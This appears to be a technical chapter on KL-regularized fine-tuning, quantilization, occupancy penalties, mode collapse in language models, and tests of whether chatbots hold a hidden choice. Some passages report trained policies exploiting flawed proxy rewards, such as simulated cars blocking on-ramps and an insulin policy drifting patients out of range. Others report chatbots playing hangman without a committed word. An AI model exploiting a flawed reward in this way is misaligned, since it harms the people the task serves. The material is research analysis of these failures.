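The protection weakens when an agent quantilizes each of many choices in turn. Suppose a disaster requires ten harmful actions in a row, and the base takes each one a tenth of the time. The base then causes the disaster once in ten billion runs. If the harmful actions also have the highest expected utility, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth takes them every time, so the disaster is certain. The tenfold increase in probability at each step compounds to a factor of 10¹⁰ over ten steps. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that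 ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Ranking whole plans instead of single actions keeps the factor at 10 for the entire run, just as a KL budget for a whole episode is stricter than the same budget at each token. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But any quantilizer depends on its base distribution. If the base is an imitation that gives a 1% probability to something no person would do, a quantilizer that samples from the top hundredth may do it every time.

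### Limiting where the agent ends up

Small changes at each step can also add up without any single one looking unusual. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated system that doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so their action probabilities stay close, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

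They propose to limit the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures instead. They assume that the training reward has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let G be the improvement in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the improvement in training reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. They prove that

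G ≥ (1/r) ( G̃ − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

The χ² divergence is the average of μ_π/μ_β − 1 over the new policy's states and actions, where μ_π and μ_β are the two policies' occupancy measures, each scaled to sum to 1. For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the true reward must improve whenever the training reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The paper also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee in general.

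χ² responds to rare events much more strongly than KL does. Its penalty grows with the ratio of the two probabilities, while KL's grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the disaster with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10% costs 9.7 nats of KL, but it makes χ² larger than 10⁴¹.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the base policy imitates typical human driving, and the training reward is average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, which human drivers almost never do. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

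| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Penalties on occupancy did best in every task, though a version computed from states alone did worse than the action penalties on traffic. Penalties on actions prevented the worst results but improved little or not at all on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The comparison uses the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do that, although the occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths.

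A tight limit on the total action divergence over an episode also limits the divergence between state-action frequencies, so the two approaches are closer than they first appear. The action divergences add up to the KL divergence between whole trajectories, which caps the divergence between state-action frequencies. A penalty on the average step fails to constrain the insulin policy because a divergence of 0.01 nats per step looks small but adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps.

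Laidlaw and colleagues treat a chatbot's whole reply as one action when it gives only a single reply, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They expect the penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. In their language-model test, χ² did slightly better than KL, scoring 16.94 to KL's 16.81. The base model scored 16.37, and training with no penalty scored 9.16.

An occupancy limit ignores the order of steps, which was the problem with the two demonstrators on the ring. It also measures distance from the base policy, so if that policy is an imitation, the limit doesn't remove the probability the imitation gives to things no demonstrator would do.

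### Clones that are too certain

The ideal imitator in Cohen and colleagues' theorem leaves many possibilities open in a new situation, but cloned robot policies often settle on a narrow range of actions. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that when neural networks output a bell curve over actions, the curve became extremely narrow in states far from the demonstrations, where the network had the least reason to be confident. Training rewards a good fit to the recorded states but does not constrain the width of the curve elsewhere.

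If the agent's curve and the clone's both have standard deviation σ and their centers are a distance m apart, the KL divergence between them is

m² / (2σ²)

For m = 0.5, this is 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty then pulls the agent toward the clone's prediction even where that prediction is poor. The gradients also become very large, which makes training slow and unstable. Setting a minimum σ limits the size of the penalty and gradients, but the agent is still pulled toward poor predictions.

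Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. This weakened the penalty in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and the agents learned substantially better on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. The extra freedom helped because the reward described what the researchers wanted. If the reward is flawed, the same freedom lets the agent exploit the flaw in the situations the demonstrations cover least.

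## Does fine-tuning settle on one way of answering or keep the human spread?

Fine-tuning can make rare human behavior common, as the silent teacher showed. It can also change the proportions of common behaviors. If a thousand people name a cat, they choose many different names. A base model roughly reproduces that spread, but a fine-tuned model may give the same name in almost every conversation. Researchers call this loss diversity collapse or mode collapse. A demonstrator might choose any one of these answers, but together they vary less than people's answers do.

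### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has an exact best policy. Write π₀ for the base model, R(y) for the reward of answer y, and β for the strength of the penalty (λ in the previous section). The objective is

J(π) = E_π[ R(y) ] − β KL(π || π₀)

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(R/β) and normalizing:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

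where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence, hence the title of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. That paper criticizes standard reinforcement learning as an objective for language models because it leads to distribution collapse.

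The ratio between any two answers doesn't depend on Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = ( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β )

Suppose first that two answers earn the same reward and the base model gives them in a ratio of 90 to 10. The exponential is then 1, so the best policy keeps that ratio whatever β is, though fine-tuning makes worse answers less likely.

Suppose the base model gives each of two answers half the time, one earns 0.1 more reward than the other, and the KL penalty weight β is 0.02. The odds become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the better answer appears 99.3% of the time. Moving from an even split to 99.3% raises the average reward by 0.049 and uses 0.65 nats of KL, for a penalty of only 0.013. This collapse results from the objective rather than a training fault, since a policy that kept both answers equally common would score worse. Completely dropping one of two equally common answers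 uses only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so even a tight KL budget hardly discourages it.

Small differences in reward are common when the reward comes from people's preferences. Reward models usually score two answers so that the difference between their scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first. If 55% of people prefer it, the difference is ln(55/45), or 0.2. If the base model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.02, the best policy gives the majority's choice about 23,000 times as often as the other.

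### A collapsed target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that loss of variety often comes from solving the stated problem correctly. They note that β is commonly set to 0.001. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴³.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, arguing that KL regularization prevents mode collapse because every answer the base model can give keeps a probability above zero. Those probabilities do stay above zero, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

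Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one, KL(π₀ || π), changes the best policy to

π(y) = β π₀(y) / ( Λ − R(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't the same as minimizing forward KL to some fixed target, and that it doesn't guarantee variety. The table applies both formulas to two answers, A and B.

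| Base split (A/B) | A's reward minus B's | β | Best split, reverse KL penalty | Best split, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0 | any | 90/10 | 90/10 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 73/27 | 71/29 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 99.3/0.7 | 91/9 |
| 10/90 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 94/6 | 82/18 |

When rewards differ, the forward penalty favors the higher-reward answer less strongly than the reverse penalty does, especially at small β. With β = 0.001 and a base model equally likely to give either answer, the odds are about 200 to 1 under the forward penalty and 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse. When rewards are equal, the choice of penalty makes no difference, and neither penalty raises a rare correct answer relative to a common one.

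GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several random seeds and values of β. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

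The runs collapsed more than the formula predicts. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would lose the 2s only if the base model hardly ever gave them. It wouldn't switch to giving only 2s, as a minority of the runs did. The formula explains why the objective doesn't restore a neglected answer, but something in the training must have removed the rest of the variety.

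Their remedy changes the reward. It picks an anchor z, the answer with the highest base probability among those whose reward passes a threshold, and gives every other answer y above the threshold the reward

R(z) + β ( ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y) )

The extra term cancels the base model's preference. Suppose the base model gives two equally good answers 90% and 10% of the time. With β = 0.02, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.02 ln 9, or 0.044, and the best policy becomes 50/50. With this change, many runs of the number task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. The change aims for an even split rather than the human one, so if 90% of people give the first answer, the adjusted model's answers are more varied than theirs.

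### Does the fault lie in the objective or in the training?

Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to expected return, yes-or-no rewards or the direction of the KL divergence. The formula keeps two correct answers with the same reward in the same ratio as in the base model, while some of these other explanations predict that one answer will replace the other.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the way expected return weights each answer's reward by its current probability. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. For a simple policy that assigns an adjustable score to each answer and follows the exact gradient, they prove that

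d/dt ln( pᵢ/pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and wrong answers the remaining 0.1 of the time. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. Weighted by probability, the push is 0.06 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so the first answer's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. This slows as wrong answers become rarer, because the advantages shrink toward zero.

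Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization. These conclusions are too strong if the KL penalty is part of the objective. The penalty in effect changes the reward of each answer to R(y) − β ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ), which is the same for every answer when π = π*. All the advantages are then zero and the drift stops. Elsewhere they describe the penalty as opposing collapse, which fits the mathematics better.

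At small β, though, the penalty opposes collapse only weakly. Suppose a policy has drifted from an even split to 99 to 1. With β = 0.001, the penalty favors the neglected answer by only 0.001 ln 99, or 0.0046, compared with a reward of 1 for any correct answer. The neglected answer also rarely appears among the samples, so training has few chances to reinforce it. This could explain why the runs with 1 and 2 collapsed although their best policy had not, but neither paper tests this directly.

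Sinha and colleagues remove the weighting by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The policy then settles on giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would appear 53% and 47% of the time, rather than in a ratio of 148 to 1. But if one good answer earns 1 and a thousand poor ones earn 0.01 each, the good answer appears only 9% of the time. Proportional sampling therefore suits tasks where good outcomes hold nearly all of the total reward.

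They tested the idea on a grid with several equally good regions far apart, and compared it with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even though its training included a bonus for randomness. The corrected version found all the regions and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

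### When the policy can't represent the spread

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to yes-or-no rewards combined with policies that are too limited. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, and there is no penalty, every policy that is always correct gets the top score, whether it gives one correct answer or a thousand. A small KL penalty for departing from the base model breaks the tie. As the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimal policy π* approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. The filtered model keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, so in principle a weaker penalty doesn't reduce their variety.

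Fine-tuning can lose variety when the network can't represent the filtered model. Learning to spread probability over all the correct answers in the right proportions is much harder than learning to give one correct answer every time, which only requires memorizing a sequence of words. At small β, even a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety.

Dymetman illustrates this with the 27 possible sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, and the base model is correct about 35% of the time. The fine-tuned policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when choosing the third. It can guarantee a match by copying the previous symbol each time. The policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model would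 give about 49% to the six other correct sequences.

A policy with the same limited memory can stay much closer to the filtered model's spread if it minimizes forward KL from that model, but this policy was correct only 39% of the time. Reverse KL led to one correct answer, while forward KL led to a wide range of mostly wrong ones. Much the same happened with the car that had to pass the tree when its policy was limited to a single bell curve.

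A limited policy explains only part of the collapse. Dymetman also trained a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly, and at small β it still collapsed when training started from the base model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so whether training found the best available policy depended on the path it took.

### What the evidence against reverse KL shows

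Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, name the reverse KL penalty as a primary cause. They measured variety with Pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on the same kind of problem (Bird), on queries for other databases (Spider) and on mathematics. The mathematics column averages Pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64.

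| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Their forward KL method | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Their Jensen–Shannon method | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

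The results on Bird don't support the diagnosis, because the reverse KL penalty preserved more variety than no penalty and about as much as the forward KL method. The two methods differed on problems unlike the training data, where the reverse penalty was no better than no penalty, and worse on mathematics.

Besides changing the direction of the divergence, the new methods first sort the training problems by how often the base model solves them. For problems it solves at least six times out of eight, they train the model on the base model's own correct answers. For the rest, they train it for reward with no penalty. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on those correct answers.

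Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL. For each question, their method samples a group of answers, computes a target share for each from its reward, and trains the policy's relative preferences to match those shares. On optimization problems with very many possible solutions, it scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, it scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4%. They describe the method as an approximation to forward KL, but they use squared error for stability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. The target also covers only answers the current policy has just produced, so the method can slow a collapse but can't recover an answer that no longer appears.

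Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL have produced conflicting results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked significantly better. The first paper measured divergence from a reference model, while the second measured it from a modified version of the current policy.

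Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying which distribution the model should cover. Forward KL penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything the target makes likely. If the target is the base model's correct answers, as in the query-writing experiments, forward KL protects what the model already knew. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the target is the new data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how forward KL can then pull probability away from old knowledge to cover the new examples, while reverse KL can let the model adapt to the new task and keep its old knowledge.

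Reverse KL can also preserve variety if the reward favors it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model gives too rarely and negative for outputs it gives too often. The optimum under a reverse KL penalty is then exactly the desired mixture of two modes. The direction of KL is decisive only when the network can't represent its target or training doesn't reach it.

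*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) keeps the filtered model as its target and varies the divergence between forward and reverse KL. In its tests on mathematical proofs, training close to the reverse KL end solved more problems with one attempt than training at the forward KL end (72.0% versus 61.8%), but fewer within 256 attempts (82.5% versus 88.0%).

### Setting the share of biographies about women

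Instead of preserving whatever spread the base model has, a developer can choose the proportions. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, do this with moment constraints, which fix the average of a feature over all of a model's outputs. If φᵢ(x) is a feature of text x and mᵢ is the average wanted, they look for the distribution p that minimizes

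KL(p || π₀), subject to E_p[ φᵢ(x) ] = mᵢ for every i

Apart from limiting cases, such as a feature that every text must have, the solution belongs to an exponential family:

p(x) = π₀(x) exp( Σᵢ θᵢφᵢ(x) ) / Z

With a uniform base, this is the maximum-entropy matching used for drivers' routes. It is also the optimum of fine-tuning with β = 1 and reward Σᵢ θᵢφᵢ(x). Here we solve for the reward that produces the proportions we want, whereas ordinary fine-tuning starts with a fixed reward, and the proportions result from it.

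Khalifa and colleagues applied it to a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia biographies, 7.4% of which were about women, and set the target at 50%. Let φ be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. The odds have to rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so e^θ is 12.5 and θ is 2.53. The target is only 0.65 nats from the base model. With a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, the optimum would reach 50% only at β = 0.40. At β = 0.02, almost every biography would be about a woman.

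A model can meet this constraint without blending anything inside a single biography, because the feature is always 0 or 1 and averages one half only if half the texts have it. The method multiplies the probabilities of all biographies of women by one factor and those of all other biographies by another. This changes how often each kind appears without changing the relative probabilities of texts within each kind.

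A graded feature, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, gives no such protection, because different mixes of texts can have the same average. Even a yes-or-no feature constrains only the property it measures. If a classifier accepts a biography that changes its subject's sex halfway through, such texts stay rare only because the base model gives them low probability.

The formula scores each text but gives no quick way to sample from the distribution, so the researchers trained a network to approximate it by minimizing forward KL from p. The network's output moved toward the targets but often fell short. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%. In a test with four targets, science rose from 1.5% to 20% and art from about 10% to 32%, against targets of 40% each. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, close to their targets of 10%. When every biography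 had to be about a scientist and half had to be about women, 75% were about scientists and 29% were about women. The target distributions satisfy the constraints, so the shortfall comes from the approximation.

*MaD-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. It counts how often the model gives each kind of output and sets the rewards to move these frequencies toward a chosen distribution. Its rewards are closely related to GAIL's, but it doesn't need a discriminator to estimate how far the model is from the target, because the target is known.

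### Coherent answers and varied answers

Whether answers make sense is separate from whether they vary as people's do, as Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with "very positive" text shows. Reinforcement learning without a penalty produced texts that differed from one another but made little sense, such as one that began "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". Adding a KL penalty restored the grammar, but 4,418 of 10,000 samples were the same sentence, thanking the reader for supporting journalism, and 3,560 were copies of another text. A reader who saw only one of these samples would find nothing wrong with it. The distributional method produced texts that made sense and differed from one another.

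Testing answers one at a time can't show that a model has settled on one way of answering. Measuring how much its answers vary can show this, but not whether the answers make sense. Neither method shows whether the model stays consistent within a conversation.

Pass@k combines correctness and variety, but it can reward guessing. On a true-or-false question, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. Li, Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they applied their Jensen–Shannon method to every training problem, including those the base model rarely solved. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model's 75.0%, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. They say they aim to preserve the diversity of correct solutions, not the noise of incorrect ones.

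Different methods may be useful for a calculation, but variation in the final answer is mostly error. Variety in methods helps most when something, such as a proof checker, can check the results, because a failed attempt then wastes only computing time. A person who gets one unchecked answer is usually better off with the most reliable one.

Drug discovery calls for a variety of candidate molecules. GX-Chen and colleagues counted how many different high-scoring molecules a model found in 10,000 evaluations. On one task, their adjusted reward raised the average count from 6,569 to 6,834. Broader measures of chemical difference hardly changed, so most of the extra molecules were probably variations on familiar structures.

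Creative requests also call for variety, though the loss of variety from fine-tuning can be small. On a set of open-ended prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues estimated how many distinct ideas a chat model gave in ten answers. The estimate was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO, a difference well within the margin of error. With the adjusted reward and a forward KL penalty, it rose to 4.62, and those answers also scored highest on a separate reward model.

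A simulated survey, by contrast, should reproduce the proportions of answers in the population. If 70% of people would say yes, a model that always says yes is wrong about the population, and so is one that says yes half the time. A developer who knows the proportions can set them directly, as Khalifa and colleagues did.

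## Do language models trained on many authors keep to one?

Language models largely keep to one author, because each prediction takes into account the words they have already produced. They do this even though their training text comes from a vast number of authors and nothing in next-word prediction requires them to pick one. This matters when a model simulates interviews. Answering yes in 70% of them may be the right proportion, but each interview should also read as if one person gave all the answers.

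### Two critics and Bayes' rule

Suppose the training text consists of unsigned reviews by two critics who wrote equally many. Nine in ten of the generous critic's sentences are praise, and nine in ten of the harsh critic's are complaints. Let θ stand for the critic. The best prediction of the next sentence x averages over the two:

P(x | text so far) = Σ P(x | θ) P(θ | text so far)

By Bayes' rule, each sentence of praise multiplies the odds that the author is the generous critic by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each complaint divides them by 9.

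| Text so far | Probability of the generous critic | Probability that the next sentence is praise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Praise | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Praise, praise | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Praise, complaint | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A predictor that writes a review by sampling from these probabilities is equally likely to start with praise or criticism, and its later sentences mostly match the first. Although no step of the calculation selects a critic, multiplying the predictions gives every review the same probability as a mixed policy that picks a critic at the start and keeps to that choice. In ten-sentence reviews, both this predictor and each critic write between four and six sentences of praise about 1.3% of the time. A predictor with the right overall proportions but no access to earlier sentences dithers, producing such a mix 66% of the time.

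Real authors differ in far more than temperament. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses θ for anything the author has access to and the model doesn't, such as an intention or an emotional state. Since nobody knows what form θ takes, developers train a network to produce the left-hand side of the equation directly.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) similarly describes a chatbot as keeping a distribution over characters and narrowing it as the conversation goes on, instead of committing to one character in advance. The narrowing can also reverse, because a user can steer the conversation toward a quite different character. In the example, a user who adds three complaints after two sentences of praise moves the odds from 81 to 1 in favor of the generous critic to 9 to 1 against, even though a real generous critic would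 have stayed generous.

### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot in the first role need not have chosen an object. It can simply make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns this into a classroom exercise and compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise" version of the game, in which the object emerges from the questions.

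A model that hasn't chosen a number in advance can still produce the same conversations as a person who has. Suppose people asked to think of a number from 1 to 10 choose each equally often. A perfect predictor then answers yes to "Is it above 5?" half the time. After a yes, it names each number from 6 to 10 with probability 1/5. The conversation "yes, 8" therefore has probability 1/10, the same as with a person. A judge who reads only finished conversations can't tell the two apart, however many they read. The difference appears only when the final answer is regenerated, because a person would say 8 again and the predictor would do so one time in five.

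Some person would have produced each of such a predictor's conversations, so it hasn't failed. A predictor fails only if it is imperfect and its answers fit no single object, which is uncommon in short games. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) had models choose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradicting itself in 95.5% of games, and the cheapest model in the same family in 82.5%.

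### Tests for a hidden choice

Longer games expose more contradictions. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models up to 250 questions per game about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

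Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden choice, but one of their own results suggests a different main cause. They repeated the test while telling GPT-4o the object at every step and giving it the correct order of all the objects by size, weight and so on. GPT-4o no longer had to remember its choice or recall how the objects ranked, yet it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games, compared with 173 without this help. Most of the contradictions must therefore come from something else, such as errors in comparing the objects.

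In another test, they ask a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, ask whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes must add up to 1. For 11 of 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, because they nearly always said no, whatever the number. A few came close to 1, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and one version of GPT-4o at 1.09, and most of the yes answers were to 7, a number that people also favor.

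If the rates at which a model says yes to each of the ten numbers add up to far more or less than 1, that is good evidence that it had not secretly chosen a number. A sum of 1 is not evidence that it had, because a perfect predictor would say yes to each number as often as people choose it, and its rates would add up to 1 without any choice. The models that always said no failed at the simpler task of imitating the frequencies of human answers. Each "no" is plausible on its own, but no group of people would deny all ten numbers.

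In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) copied the conversation after every turn of the game and asked the model, in the copy, which of ten options it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed from one turn to the next 23% to 43% of the time, depending on the task, and at least once in every game. Yet the evaluators found no contradictions in its public answers. Versions of the models that reason before answering changed their selection about as often. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden goals drift.

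Shkolnikov (2026) disputes this interpretation in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, arguing that the models had no goal that could drift. A standard language model's state depends only on the text it has processed. If the instruction is to choose secretly and reply "DONE", every run contains the same text at that point, so runs can't differ in what the model has chosen. In tests of two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, later answers were spread across all ten options. When the instructions named the secret option, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the apparent drift almost vanished. When a model picked an option itself and the pick stayed in the text, later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

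These results fit the example of the two critics. The models reliably keep to a choice once it is in the text, but when they are told to choose silently, the text contains no choice to keep to. The argument about identical runs does not rule out a model settling on the same option in every run, but this is unlikely here because the answers varied.

A model can choose between conflicting sources shortly before its answer reveals the choice. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that disagreed and trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, which document its answer would follow. The classifier was almost always right when it used activity from the moment the answer was forming. In the Qwen model, it was much less accurate when it used activity from the end of the question.

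### Models with private reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could easily play the game properly by recording the object in a monologue that the user can't see. Reasoning models produce such a monologue, but many chat systems delete it after each reply. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't be faithful to a hidden word. Suppose GALAXY and JUNGLE both fit the blanks, and the player asks for an A. The correct answer is yes for GALAXY and no for JUNGLE. But the agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of answering yes is also the same.

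This happened in a demonstration with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Its reasoning summary showed that it picked GALAXY in the first turn, but when the user asked for an A, it said no and reasoned as if the word were JUNGLE. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played without a stored word, and all three admitted this when the user pressed them.

The proof sets a stricter standard than avoiding contradictions, since a perfect predictor could play a whole game of hangman that looked human without ever choosing a secret word. To test whether an agent had chosen one, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and split it into several copies. They asked one copy to reveal the secret and asked the others about specific candidates, all of which fit the game so far. The agent passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. They also ran a version in which the agent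 plays a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, reasoning deleted | Diagnosis, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

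Keeping the reasoning made a large difference in almost every case. The exception was Qwen3 32B on diagnosis, where it often revealed the illness. Four commercial and research memory tools mostly did no better than deleting the reasoning, because they store what the participants have said, which doesn't include the secret.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) found the same dependence in a long calculation. A GPT-OSS model kept track of its work across 196 steps when the software returned its private reasoning to it each time, but success collapsed when the software removed that reasoning. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help.

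Among newer models, Qwen3.8-Flash can retain its reasoning throughout a conversation, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash does so only when it is using tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026). Whether a chatbot can keep a secret therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

Private reasoning can also let a model avoid choosing early. Huang and colleagues told models to think of four numbers and then led them through a magic trick, a series of rearrangements and removals that always leaves two matching numbers. Models that answered directly rarely got a match, and the best got one 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got a match every time. It could invent the four numbers at the end, work through the whole trick in its reasoning and then report the result.

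### The doctor's reason and the imitator's guess

The inference that keeps a model to one author can mislead it about the world. Suppose two equally common illnesses look alike but need different drugs. A doctor examines each patient and always prescribes the right drug. The records contain the prescription and the outcome but not the examination.

An imitator trained on these records picks each drug half the time, much as the agent at the poisoned doors guesses. In the records, a prescription for drug A always means that the patient has illness A, so once the imitator has prescribed A, it also predicts recovery with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It treats its own action as evidence about something it never observed. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and illustrate it with a prize and a frog in two boxes.

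The mistake matters most when the agent has to act again. Suppose now that the doctor prescribes the right drug 95% of the time, independently each week. The right drug brings improvement within a week 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. The imitator prescribes A and the patient doesn't improve. If it counts its own prescription as evidence, the odds in favor of illness A are

(0.95/0.05) × (0.2/0.8) = 4.75

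or 83%. The first factor should not be there, because no examination lay behind the prescription. Without it, the odds are 0.25, or 20%.

| Who prescribes | Repeats the drug after a week without improvement | Gives the wrong drug in both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 79% | 0.25% |
| Imitator that counts its own prescription as evidence | 79% | 41% |
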